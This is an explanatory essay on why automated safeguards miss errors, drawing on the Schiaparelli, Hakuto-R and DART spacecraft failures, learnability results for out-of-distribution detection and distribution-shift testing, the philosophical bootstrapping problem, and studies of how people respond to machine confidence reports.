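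| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground, 37 seconds before the planned landing time |

According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters should have fired for about 30 seconds and stopped 1.8 metres above the ground. The software was designed to stop them when the lander's energy, the sum of an altitude term and a speed term, fell below a threshold. At the estimated altitude of −3.6 kilometres, the altitude term was about −13,000 joules per kilogram in Martian gravity. The speed term would have been only about 11,000 even at the speed of the final impact. The total was below the threshold from the start, so the software stopped the thrusters after 3 seconds, as soon as the control logic allowed. It then switched on the instruments meant for use on the ground while the lander was still falling.

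Simple tests could have exposed the error. Altitude can't be negative, a lander can't drop from 3.7 kilometres to below ground in one second, and a radar that points at the sky doesn't receive echoes from the ground. The inquiry board recommended such tests. It also believed that the lander might still have landed after the saturation, for example by using the radar to work out which way was down.

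The engineers had not planned for saturation because their simulations made it look unlikely. They had simulated many descents under randomly varied conditions, but their parachute model left out the rapid changes in the canopy's area that occur at supersonic speeds. When NASA engineers simulated the same descent with a more detailed model, a significant number of runs exceeded the sensor's limit. The main contractor had also assumed how the sensor would behave in the simulations, and nobody tested how the real unit behaved when saturated once the manufacturer had delivered it.

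### Hakuto-R Mission 1

The Tokyo company ispace tried to land its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, in Atlas crater on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. The software got the lander's altitude from an inertial estimate, calculated from measured accelerations and rotations, and from a laser rangefinder, which measured the distance to the ground. The two agreed at first, as SpaceNews reported from a company briefing.

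When the lander crossed the crater's rim, the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude jumped by the same amount. ispace (2023) found that the software had a filter that rejected altitude readings too far from the lander's own estimate. The filter treated the jump as a sensor fault, and the software ignored the rangefinder from then on.

The rangefinder was working correctly. Without its readings, nothing corrected the inertial estimate, which may be why the final error of about 5 kilometres was larger than the jump at the rim. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second while upright, as it should have just before touchdown. Its estimated altitude was zero, but its true altitude was about 5 kilometres. At 1 metre per second, it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. It ran out of propellant long before that and fell.

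Radio amateurs had followed the lander's signal. Cardona, Estévez and colleagues (2023) report in *Analysis of HAKUTO-R Spacecraft Landing on the Moon, 2023-Apr-25* that shifts in its frequency indicated free fall for the last 88 seconds. That roughly fits ispace's figure of 5 kilometres, since a fall from that height in lunar gravity takes about 79 seconds.

ispace chose the filter deliberately. Ryo Ujiie, its chief technology officer, said at the briefing that the filter made the control system "more robust against a sensor hardware failure". Sensors do fail, and ispace (2025) traced the June 2025 crash of its second lander to a rangefinder that was late in providing valid measurements. A filter against wrong readings would not have helped there, because the lander lacked usable readings when it needed them.

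The first lander's filter might have caused no trouble at the original landing site. The company had planned to land on a flat plain, Lacus Somniorum, and chose the crater only after completing its critical design review in February 2021. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that ispace had tested the descent to the plain extensively. But its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. According to Quartz, Ujiie called the question "very hypothetical" but said the lander might have had a chance at the original site.

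This was a case of distribution shift. The filter's rule was reasonable over a plain, where a sudden 3-kilometre jump in the readings would almost certainly have meant a faulty rangefinder, but a working rangefinder was bound to produce such a jump over the rim of a deep crater.

### DART

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) on 15 April 2005 to approach an old communications satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without human help. DART hit the satellite less than 11 hours into the 24-hour mission. NASA withheld the full investigation report because of export controls, but published a summary, *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*.

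DART's navigation software continually compared its estimates of position and speed with measurements. If the two differed too much, it discarded its estimates and restarted from the main GPS receiver's readings. This reset should have restored a good estimate, but the receiver's velocity reading was always off by about 0.6 metres per second. The software reset itself about once every three minutes throughout the mission, and in three minutes an uncorrected velocity error of that size shifts the estimated position by 108 metres.

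Later measurements could have corrected the estimate after each reset, but the software gave them too little weight. This weight, called the gain, acts like *K* in a Kalman filter. Engineers had lowered it shortly before launch and, under schedule pressure, had not tested the change adequately. The investigators found that the original, higher gain would have ended the cycle of resets.

The simulations before launch did not reveal the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. The real receiver had a known fault, and the team had never installed a fix for it. Most of the team did not know that the navigation software used the receiver's velocity reading, so those who tested the receiver saw no need to correct the fault.

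The wrong estimates first wasted fuel, because the craft kept firing its thrusters to correct its path. The estimates became dangerous as it got closer to the satellite. DART carried a video guidance sensor that could measure the direction to the satellite and, within 200 metres, the distance. But the software would use the distance measurements only after the craft had passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. It then had increasingly accurate directions to the satellite but no accurate distance, so it steered towards the satellite but could not control the gap between them.

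A collision-avoidance program activated 83 seconds before the impact. It used the same navigation data as the guidance program steering DART. At the moment of impact, DART was approaching the satellite at 1.5 metres per second, but its navigation system computed that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second.

The software was also wrong about the craft's fuel, but this error made it too cautious. It overestimated how fast the craft was using fuel, and a little under four minutes after the collision it calculated that the supply had reached its lower limit and began the manoeuvres for leaving the satellite. About 30 per cent of the fuel was left, which would have allowed the mission to continue for some minutes, though not long enough to meet its objectives with such poor navigation.

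### How the safeguards failed

Schiaparelli's consistency check detected a real conflict, but the software treated the wrong component as faulty. Hakuto-R's filter made the same kind of mistake, and the software then stopped using the rangefinder readings, which would have contradicted the estimated altitude and could have corrected the error. DART's collision-avoidance program had no conflict to detect because it used the same position and speed estimates as the guidance program.

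A separate distance sensor could have helped DART, provided that its collision-avoidance program used it, but would not have helped Schiaparelli or Hakuto-R. A second radar on Schiaparelli would have measured the same distance as the first, and the software would still have multiplied that distance by the wrong cosine. A second rangefinder on Hakuto-R would also have recorded the jump at the rim, and the same filter would have rejected both readings. NASA's investigators recommended that future craft like DART have collision sensing completely independent of the main navigation sensors.

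When a sensor conflicts with an internal estimate, it is better for software to compare possible explanations than to always believe the sensor. Both landers had a working distance sensor and a wrong internal estimate, but DART's GPS receiver gave a wrong velocity reading, which the software accepted in full at each reset. On Schiaparelli, echoes from the ground were easy to explain if the lander was upright but impossible to explain if it was upside down. On Hakuto-R, software with a map of the crater could have predicted a jump in measured distance at the rim, so a working rangefinder would have been the more likely explanation.

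The designers had not prepared the software for those explanations. Schiaparelli's engineers had planned for a radar fault but not for a wrong estimate of the craft's orientation. DART's engineers had analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if it worked badly. The simulations left out the changing area of Schiaparelli's parachute, the relevant terrain on Hakuto-R's route and the error in DART's GPS receiver, so running them more times would not have revealed any of these causes.

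### What the operators saw and could do

DART's ground crew noticed irregularities in the navigation system before the craft began its close approach. They then saw that it was using far more fuel than planned and realised that the mission would probably end early. They could not intervene because DART's designers, who wanted to demonstrate full autonomy, had given it no means of receiving commands. People had committed to relying on the software when they chose this design before launch, so the case does not show misplaced trust by the operators during the flight.

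ESA's controllers couldn't have helped Schiaparelli either, because the whole descent took about six minutes and a radio signal from Mars needed almost ten to reach Earth. ESA's *Schiaparelli descent data* (2016), published the next day, describes experts still analysing the data the lander had sent to its mothership.

The controllers in Tokyo, by contrast, could follow the landing almost live, since a radio signal from the Moon takes little more than a second to arrive. Ujiie later explained that the telemetry had indicated that the first lander was on the surface when it was not, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. In a statement on the day of the landing, ispace (2023) said the controllers saw that the lander was upright on its final approach, but had no data indicating a touchdown after the scheduled time. They then saw the estimated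 propellant reach its lower limit and the descent speed rise rapidly, and the signal stopped.

The missing touchdown signal was a reason to doubt the estimated altitude, but the controllers had little time to act on it. ispace gave the scheduled landing time as about 1:40 a.m. in one statement and about 1:43 in another. Judging by the radio amateurs' record, the fall began at about 1:43:40. The lander was following pre-set commands, as ispace (2023) had announced before the descent, and it is unclear whether anyone could have made the software accept the rangefinder's readings again in time. This accident comes closest of the three to misplaced trust, but there is no evidence that an operator could have intervened and chose not to because of the false altitude.

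### Why accidents don't reveal how often checks work

These three cases can't show how often such checks fail or how often they save a mission, because investigators study crashes far more closely than successful landings. Suppose a filter like Hakuto-R's rejects readings on 100 landings, and the sensor is faulty on 90 of them. Suppose also that each correct rejection prevents a crash and each wrong one causes a crash. Accident reports would describe the 10 crashes the filter caused, while the 90 flights it saved would count as ordinary landings. An engineer who removed the filter because of those reports would prevent the 10 crashes but allow 90 others.

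Bad checks can also go unnoticed when a mission succeeds. Tolker-Nielsen writes that Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely if the saturation flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. In that case, engineers would probably never have discovered the other root causes, including the lack of any test for a wrong orientation.

The accidents also don't show how much of the blame belongs to the checks. NASA's investigators concluded that removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented DART's mishap. *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (Malik, 2006) quotes the board's chairman, Scott Croomes, as saying that "this almost worked". An accurate GPS receiver might have prevented the collision even with the same flawed safeguard, just as a flat landing site might have saved Hakuto-R.

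At least one safeguard protected a similar mission. In DARPA's 2007 Orbital Express mission, the servicing craft ASTRO practised docking with the satellite NextSat. On 11 May, ASTRO was 10 metres from NextSat when the computer that processed its navigation sensors failed. According to a DARPA statement in *DARPA's Orbital Express Encounters Serious Sensor Flight Computer Anomaly* (Cowing, 2007), the fault-protection software reacted immediately and moved ASTRO to a point 120 metres away. *Computer problem interrupts satellite servicing demo* (Clark, 2007) reports that avoiding a collision was this software's highest priority.

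The two craft then drifted several kilometres apart. Unlike DART's ground team, the controllers could send commands, and Spaceflight Now describes how they worked out a path to guide ASTRO back. Howard, Heaton and colleagues report in *Orbital Express Advanced Video Guidance Sensor* that the craft spent eight days apart before ASTRO docked again, using the same type of video sensor that DART had carried. But ASTRO's fault was easier to detect than DART's, because ASTRO's computer had stopped supplying critical navigation data, while DART's navigation system kept supplying plausible but wrong figures. The successful abort therefore doesn't show whether ASTRO's software would have noticed a distance estimate that was wrong by 130 metres.

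## Can a check detect its own blind spots?

Every check described so far misses some errors, so a check that could detect its own misses would be useful. A check can find many errors, including some of its own, but it can't find every error unless its data determine whether the task will succeed. It also can't certify itself, because a faulty check may pass its own test as easily as a sound one.

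### Two situations with the same data

Suppose the doughnut truck's route goes through a tunnel that the roadside sensors don't cover. When the tunnel is empty, the truck gets through 95 per cent of the time. When the gang is waiting inside, it gets through 15 per cent of the time. The sensors detect no motorcycles on either kind of day, so the software receives the same data. The argument that no check can find every error goes like this:

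1. A check's verdict depends only on the data it receives.
2. Two situations can give a check the same data even though the machine will probably succeed in one and fail in the other.
3. The check therefore gives the same verdict in both.
4. The right verdicts differ, so the check is wrong in at least one of the two situations.

A competence report has the same problem. If the software reports a probability *r*, its errors on the two kinds of day are at least 0.95 − *r* and *r* − 0.15. These add up to 0.8, so at least one error must be 0.4 or more. A report of 0.55 is off by 0.4 every day, while a report of 0.95 is exactly right when the tunnel is empty and off by 0.8 when it isn't.

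It is hard to deny that a check's verdict depends only on its data, if "data" includes logs, maps and the designers' assumptions. Even a check that makes random choices has the same probability of reaching each verdict in two situations that produce the same data. A faster computer can process the data differently but can't add to it. The argument therefore depends on whether such pairs of situations exist, which varies by check and place. A camera in the tunnel would let the check tell empty days from ambushes, though the gang could still hide somewhere else.

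The problem can arise even when the data differ. Suppose a microphone near the tunnel picks up engine noise on 30 per cent of ambush days and 10 per cent of empty days. An alarm triggered by the noise misses 70 per cent of ambushes and goes off on 10 per cent of empty days. These error rates add up to 80 per cent, and no other rule based on this microphone can achieve a lower total. In general, the two rates add up to at least 1 − *d*, where *d* is the total variation distance, the most that the probability of any set of readings differs between the two situations. Here *d* is 0.2, and for identical data it is 0.

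The designer can still choose which error to risk. Software that raised the alarm every day would never miss an ambush, but the supervisor would have to cancel every delivery.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

One way to avoid such pairs would be a detector that recognises anything unlike its training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when this is possible. Their detector trains only on ordinary inputs, then has to separate ordinary from foreign inputs in a mixture of both. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest that any detector of the permitted kind could achieve as the training data grow. This has to hold for every combination of ordinary and foreign inputs under consideration.

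If every possible combination is allowed, the problem is learnable only for trivial kinds of detector, because the two kinds of data can overlap. Suppose dry roads give grip readings between 0.6 and 0.9, and wet roads between 0.4 and 0.7. A reading of 0.65 could come from either. The best label for it depends on how often wet roads produce that reading, which a detector can't learn from dry-road data.

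Fang and colleagues proved that detection can fail even without overlap. One of their theorems covers kinds of detector with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that such detectors can divide into "ordinary" and "foreign" in every possible way. In standard machine learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible, but here it does not if the detectors can flag any given input and can accept infinitely many inputs. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but the number is so large that the guarantee probably means little in practice.

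More flexible detectors would not solve the problem. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) allowed every conceivable detector and still found that a lack of overlap between ordinary and foreign inputs is not enough. Their proof uses the numbers between 0 and 1, any one of which may be the foreign input. After any number of ordinary examples, countless unseen numbers remain. A detector that flags them all will flag ordinary inputs, while one that accepts them all will accept the foreign one. When a share *α* of inputs is foreign, no method can guarantee an expected error below *α*(1 − *α*). With 10 per cent foreign inputs, that limit is 9 per cent, compared with an error of 10 per cent for a detector that accepts everything.

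Detection becomes possible if engineers can assume more about the inputs:

| Assumption | What the detector accepts | Can engineers say in advance how much data is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign inputs are at least a known distance from ordinary ones | Anything within that distance of a training example | Yes, if ordinary inputs also lie in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and either ordinary or foreign inputs thin out gradually, at a known maximum rate | Areas close to training examples, or areas where they are dense | Yes, under the same condition |
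| No overlap, and ordinary inputs are spread continuously over a region without dents or holes | Anything in the region that the training examples enclose | No, not with two or more measurements |

Where the last column is "no", the detector can reach any required accuracy given enough data, but no fixed amount is enough in every case. The word "continuously" also matters, because if nearly all ordinary inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the region enclosed by any finite set of examples leaves out nearly all of them.

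Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well because real data often have convenient properties like these. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training images, but they warn against expecting one detector to work everywhere. The engineer also has to know the properties beforehand. A detector trained only on ordinary inputs has no data on how much foreign inputs differ from them, so it can't test the assumption behind its own guarantee.

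Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the gang in the tunnel, because every reading on the day of an ambush is ordinary.

### What inputs without outcomes can certify

A more ambitious approach tests whether a trained model will make accurate predictions in a new setting. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give an algorithm training examples with known outcomes, plus inputs from the new setting without outcomes. The algorithm either rejects the new setting or accepts it and supplies a predictor. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

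- Soundness: if it accepts, the predictor's error rate in the new setting is below a chosen limit.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Completeness rules out an algorithm that avoids errors by rejecting every input. The result is so strong because it requires no assumptions about the new inputs.

Suppose the truck can climb a hill if its load is below some limit. In training, it managed every load up to 7.9 tonnes and failed with every load of 8.1 tonnes or more, so the limit lies between the two. For a new town, the engineers have a list of planned loads but no results. If 1 per cent of those loads are between 7.9 and 8.1 tonnes, the software can accept, because every limit that fits the training data gives the same answer for the other 99 per cent. If 40 per cent are in that gap, it should reject. Klivans and colleagues call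 such a gap a disagreement region. Some of their other algorithms compare training with the new setting by taking averages of the measurements and of products of measurements, and reject if these differ too much.

This reasoning assumes that the hill in the new town is equally steep. If it is steeper, the limit may be only 6 tonnes. The list of loads would look the same, so the software would still accept and would wrongly predict success for loads between 6 and 8 tonnes.

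The theory has a term for this problem, the joint error λ, which is the lowest sum of the error rates in training and in the new setting that any single permitted rule can achieve. Suppose the limit is 8 tonnes in the old town and 6 in the new one, and loads range evenly from 0 to 10 tonnes in both. A limit of 8 is right for the old town but wrong for 20 per cent of loads in the new one. A limit of 7 is wrong for 10 per cent in each. No limit gives a total below 20 per cent, so λ is 0.2. When λ is not zero, soundness guarantees only that the error rate is at most a constant multiple of λ plus a small margin. Nobody can work out λ from the list of loads, because it depends on what happens on the new hill.

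Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence, using a version of the two-situations argument. They consider two new settings with identical inputs. In one, every input has the same outcome as in training, and in the other, every outcome is reversed. The algorithm has to treat both settings alike, and completeness requires it to accept. A predictor that is almost always right in one setting is then almost always wrong in the other. The researchers call this example contrived, and no engineer expects a truck to manage heavy loads and fail with light ones. But a steeper hill is a realistic change, and it reverses the outcome for a fifth of the loads.

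The test can also need an impractical amount of data. One theorem concerns monotone rules, under which adding a favourable feature never turns a success into a failure. With *d* yes-or-no features, any such test needs at least 2^(0.04*d) examples from one setting or the other once *d* is large enough. For 1,000 features, the formula gives about a trillion examples.

Later work made the tests more practical. The original completeness condition lets an algorithm reject a harmless change, such as a town with slightly lighter loads. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that must also accept many harmless changes. It also separated training from testing, so a buyer could test a model someone else trained. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks,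 and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) covers tests that tolerate small shifts. The error bounds in both still contain λ.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out a standard bound that shows which part of the error remains hidden:

error in the new setting ≤ training error + discrepancy + λ

The discrepancy measures how much more the predictor disagrees with some other permitted rule on the new inputs than on the training inputs. If the training error is 3 per cent and the discrepancy is 2 per cent, the engineers can certify an error of at most 5 per cent plus λ. If a surveyor confirms that the hills are alike and λ is at most 1 per cent, the bound is 6 per cent. If λ is 20 per cent, the bound is 25 per cent. A common technique gives more weight to training examples that resemble the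 new inputs. This reduces the discrepancy, but it can increase λ by any amount without the engineers noticing. Stavropoulos proposes a different training objective that removes the training error from the bound, but λ remains in it.

These tests turn a vague worry about new places into the specific question of whether the same loads would have the same outcomes there. The software can't determine this from the list of loads, but the surveyor can find out by measuring the hill.

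### The fuel-gauge problem

Perhaps a machine could use its own good record as evidence that it is reliable. Philosophers have examined this idea through an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets it out step by step. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works, but she has no evidence either way about whether it does. She looks at it and reasons:

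- The gauge reads "full".
- The tank is full.
- So the gauge is right on this occasion.

She does this every day, whatever the reading, and after many "correct" readings concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Her gauge is reliable, so reliabilism seems to justify each belief about the tank and therefore her conclusion, even though she has never compared the gauge with anything else.

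Titelbaum points out that if she already knew the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could make the same bad argument from a single reading. So the problem isn't that she generalises from a limited number of readings.

Bayes' rule shows why her record is worthless. Suppose she starts with a 70 per cent probability that the gauge works. Her method finds a match every day whether the gauge works or not, so after a thousand matches the probability is still 70 per cent. Now suppose she compares the gauge with a dipstick, and the two would agree on 99 per cent of days if the gauge worked but only 10 per cent if it were broken. One agreement would raise the probability to 96 per cent, and one disagreement would lower it to about 3 per cent.

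Titelbaum argues that bootstrapping is wrong because it permits a "no-lose investigation". An investigation of a claim is no-lose if a person starts without justification for the claim and knows two things in advance:

- The investigation will not justify rejecting the claim.
- If the claim is true, the investigation will justify it.

In Titelbaum's example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests, or to invent convincing ones if he has had none. The jester obeys, so the king hears such stories, as he would have in either case. It would be absurd if they justified him in believing that the jester is a ladies' man, even if they were all true.

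A truck that compared its reports with its own rollouts would be conducting this kind of investigation. But not every test that relies on a single instrument is no-lose. Titelbaum adds that Roxanne's brother may drive the car or add fuel each day before she looks. Without him, she might notice that the needle stayed on "full" over 500 kilometres of driving, which would be good evidence of a fault. An instrument's readings can therefore expose some of its errors if people know how the readings should change. A gauge that always read 5 litres too high would still pass this test, because its readings would fall at the right rate.

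### Replies that allow some self-support

The same difficulty affects human senses. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines checking a belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Another person could look, but that check also relies on eyesight. A camera could photograph the bird, but someone would have to look at the photograph, or at the output of any instrument used to analyze it. Alston calls an argument epistemically circular if it uses premises from a source to support that source's reliability. A source is "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has this flaw, and sense perception is probably a basic source.

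Alston still thought the prospects for justifying such claims were mostly good. If perception is reliable, and justification requires only reliability, then a record of successful perceptions can justify trust in it. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts, Alston later conceded that the same could be said of crystal-ball gazing. If it were reliable, its own record could show that it was. Such an argument doesn't help anyone find out which sources are reliable. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that Alston's view has even worse consequences than he thought.

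One response is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that theories without such a requirement make it too easy to know that a source is reliable. In a later paper, he adds that the problem is essentially the same whether a theory bases justification on evidence or on reliability. But a strict requirement leads to the old problem of the criterion. To establish that one source is reliable, a person needs a second source, whose reliability has to be established first, and so on until the argument returns to a source already used. According to Titelbaum, James Van Cleve concluded that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism.

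Philosophers have looked for a position between these extremes. Crispin Wright holds that people are entitled to trust a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence. A fuel gauge is not one of them, so Roxanne would still need evidence to trust hers. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, also appeals to entitlement and objects that the strict requirement demands too much reflection from ordinary believers. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that modest restrictions on the reasoning involved can block Vogel's argument without rejecting all such reasoning.

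Titelbaum identifies two further ways to avoid the problem. One is to deny that justification for a belief always extends to what the belief implies, so that Roxanne could be justified in believing that the tank is full but not that the gauge is right. The other is to hold that people who lack justification for a belief can always recognise this. They could then notice when a test failed to justify the belief, and that failure would count against the belief. Titelbaum suggests that a check may be independent partly because the person can tell if the result is bad.

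The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more limited point, which is the most useful one in this debate for the supervisor. Perhaps a circular argument can support a source that nobody has reason to doubt, but can't restore trust once there is a reason. A supervisor who has heard that the gang now uses tunnels can't settle the matter by running the truck's software again. The truck's world model is also not a basic source in Alston's sense, because people can test it with instruments and records that don't depend on it.

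### Second sensors and multiple models

Engineers can get around the two-situations argument by adding a sensor that gives different readings in the two situations. Suppose they install ten microphones along the tunnel, each of which picks up engine noise on 30 per cent of ambush days and 10 per cent of empty days, independently of the others. An alarm that goes off when at least two pick up noise misses 15 per cent of ambushes and gives a false alarm on 26 per cent of empty days. The two error rates add up to 41 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a single microphone. If all ten were in the same spot and always picked up the same sounds, the total would stay at 80 per cent.

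Titelbaum complains that philosophers say very little about what "independent" means when they recommend the dipstick. For an engineer, whether a check is independent depends on the fault. A stuck gauge needle doesn't affect the dipstick, so the dipstick can reveal it. But if the car is parked on a steep slope, the fuel collects at one end of the tank, and the gauge and dipstick may both be wrong. Checks can also share a cause of error without sharing any hardware. Two programs may use the same wrong position estimate, as DART's guidance and collision-avoidance programs did, or two teams may test their software in the same inaccurate simulator.

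When checks miss faults for the same reason, adding more checks can lower the error rate only so far. If each check misses 10 per cent of faults and the misses are independent, two checks together miss 1 per cent and three miss 0.1 per cent. But if half of each check's misses come from an assumption they all share, two checks miss about 5.3 per cent and ten still miss 5 per cent. A cruder check based on different assumptions would then be more useful than an eleventh of the same kind.

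Another option is to train a group of models separately, called an ensemble, and treat differences between their predictions as a warning. These differences can show that the training data did not settle a question. On the hill, models that put the limit at 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 tonnes disagree about a load of exactly 8 tonnes, so the supervisor should be cautious with it. But they all predict success with 7 tonnes, and on the steeper hill they are all wrong. Training more models would not help, because the testable-learning method considers every limit that fits the data and still has the same weakness. A model that took account of the hill's gradient might disagree with the others, but someone would have to think of including the gradient.

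### Learning from outcomes

Real outcomes can tell apart situations that no earlier data could. If a tunnel is at first equally likely to be empty or to hold an ambush, and the situation stays the same from one run to the next, a single capture raises the probability of an ambush to 94 per cent.

When the setting doesn't change, an engineer can easily test a predictor by collecting fresh examples with known outcomes and counting the errors, as Klivans and colleagues note. Their algorithms have to work in a new setting without known outcomes from it, and the theorem on monotone rules shows how much harder that can be.

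Relying on outcomes has drawbacks, though. The supervisor learns about the ambush only by losing a load of doughnuts. If the gang decides at random each morning whether to use the tunnel, the supervisor can't learn anything about today from yesterday's outcome. The supervisor could send an empty truck first at little cost. But if the gang lets empty trucks pass, the trial will succeed whether or not there is an ambush, which is the original problem again. A trial run is informative only if the hidden cause would affect it in the same way as the real delivery.

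Someone or something also has to record the outcome correctly. If the software marks a delivery complete when the truck's own position estimate matches the address, a navigation error could make a failed delivery count as a success. A customer's signature avoids this because it doesn't depend on the truck's navigation.

### Checks on checks

A second check can test the first, but the second may need testing too. A supervisor needs the risk to be low enough for the delivery at hand, not proof at every level, which would require endless checks. Each extra check also uses time and other resources.

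Suppose the model is invalid on 10 per cent of runs, and each undetected case costs $10,000. Without checks, the average loss is $1,000 per run. A check that catches 90 per cent of these cases reduces the loss to $100. A second check that catches 80 per cent of the rest reduces it to $20, and a third that catches half of what remains reduces it to $10. If each check costs $20 per run, the first two are worth buying and the third is not. The regress stops there because of cost, even though nobody has proved the second check sound. The calculation needs realistic detection rates, which have to come from a source other than the checks' own verdicts.

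A check can help to reveal its own faults if engineers know how it should behave when it works. When the model is right, the surprise index for a continuous quantity falls below 0.05 on about 5 per cent of readings. If it never did so in 200 independent readings, engineers would have good reason to look for a fault, because a working check with a correct model would produce such a run only about once in 28,500 times. The model's predictions might be too vague or the alarm might be broken, and the run alone would not show which.

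Engineers can also design a check so that its failure is visible. Titelbaum mentions, as a puzzle, a dashboard light that reports whether all the dashboard lights are working. An oil-pressure light has a simpler problem, because it is dark both when the pressure is fine and when the pressure is low but the bulb has burned out. Many cars therefore switch on their warning lights briefly when the driver turns the key, so that the driver can notice any that stay dark. This tests the bulb but not the pressure sensor, which needs its own test.

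Engineers can measure how much a check misses by planting faults. If the check finds 90 of 100 planted faults, it probably finds about 90 per cent of faults of that kind. The result is weak evidence of how well the check finds faults that nobody thought to plant.

Comparing two checks gives an estimate that covers some faults nobody planted. Suppose one team of testers finds 40 faults in the truck's software and another finds 30, with 24 found by both, for a total of 46. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 faults are 60 per cent of the total, so there are about 50 faults, and about 4 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. But the method assumes that the teams work independently and that both are able to find every fault. If both teams used a simulator without tunnels,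 and the software had 20 more faults that appear only in tunnels, the counts would be the same and the estimate would still be about 50, when the true number was about 70.

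## What operators infer from a confident report that is wrong

When every check misses a hidden problem, the operator must still decide how much to believe a confident report. Such a report is good evidence of success only if the software produces it much more often before successes than before failures. That difference can shrink while the reports look the same.

### How much a confident report is worth

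Suppose half of the truck's runs on a certain kind of route succeed, so the supervisor starts with a probability of 0.5. On familiar roads, the software reports "confident" before 90 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures. Out of 200 runs, that makes 90 confident reports before successes and 20 before failures. Bayes' rule gives the probability of success after a confident report:

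P(success | "confident") = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82

Then the gang switches to ambushes, which the model leaves out, and the software reports "confident" before 80 per cent of the failures. Now only 90 of every 170 confident reports come before a success, so the probability of success after a confident report is 0.53. A supervisor who assumes the old rate still holds would put it at 0.82, which is 0.29 too high.

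| | Familiar roads | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Confident" before successes | 90% | 90% |
| "Confident" before failures | 20% | 80% |
| "Confident" before all runs | 55% | 85% |
| Chance of success after "confident" | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Chance of success after "not confident" | 0.11 | 0.33 |

If a delivery earns $100 and a capture costs $200, a run with a 0.82 chance of success earns $45 on average, while one with a 0.53 chance loses $41. The supervisor would approve both. Ambushes would probably also make failures more common, which this example leaves out. If only 30 per cent of runs now succeeded, the chance of success after a confident report would be 0.33.

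The only clue in the table that doesn't depend on outcomes is the rise in confident reports from 55 to 85 per cent of runs, which a supervisor might notice. But easier roads would have the same effect. At the old rates, the software would report "confident" before 85 per cent of runs if 93 per cent of them succeeded. So the supervisor could take the extra confidence as a sign that more runs were succeeding.

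The report's usefulness depends on the ratio of the two rates, which is 4.5 on familiar roads and about 1.1 after the change. At a ratio of 1, the report is uninformative and the supervisor should keep the probability they started with. Random reports and reports that are always confident both have a ratio of 1, and researchers have tested how people respond to each.

### Experiments with wrong or meaningless confidence

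Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid with craters. Participants could switch at any time between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive. Driving it themselves slightly reduced their bonus, and losing the robot in a crater reduced it a lot. The robot reported its confidence on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, this report was based on 100 simulated runs, and for the others it was random. Everyone also did some tasks without any report.

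Teams lost the robot less often with computed reports than with none, but participants also abandoned more tasks. People drove more themselves after a "bad" or "very bad" report and left more of the driving to the robot after better ones. The researchers saw a tendency to follow the report regardless of its accuracy, but the evidence is suggestive because the statistical test pooled random and computed reports, and the computed reports alone produced much the same pattern. The researchers plotted failures and stated trust with random reports but did not test those results statistically.

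The design may also have included a wrong self-model that nobody analysed. Some participants had a robot that made half its moves at random. The paper describes simulated runs that followed the planned route-finding policy without those random moves. If the runs were done that way, even the computed reports would have overstated how well these participants' robots drove.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024) had 130 participants monitor software that sorted images. One version reported high confidence whether it was right or wrong, while the confidence of the other, calibrated version followed its accuracy more closely. Participants' stated intention to rely on the calibrated version grew over time. Intention is weaker evidence than behaviour, but participants also did better at the task with that version.

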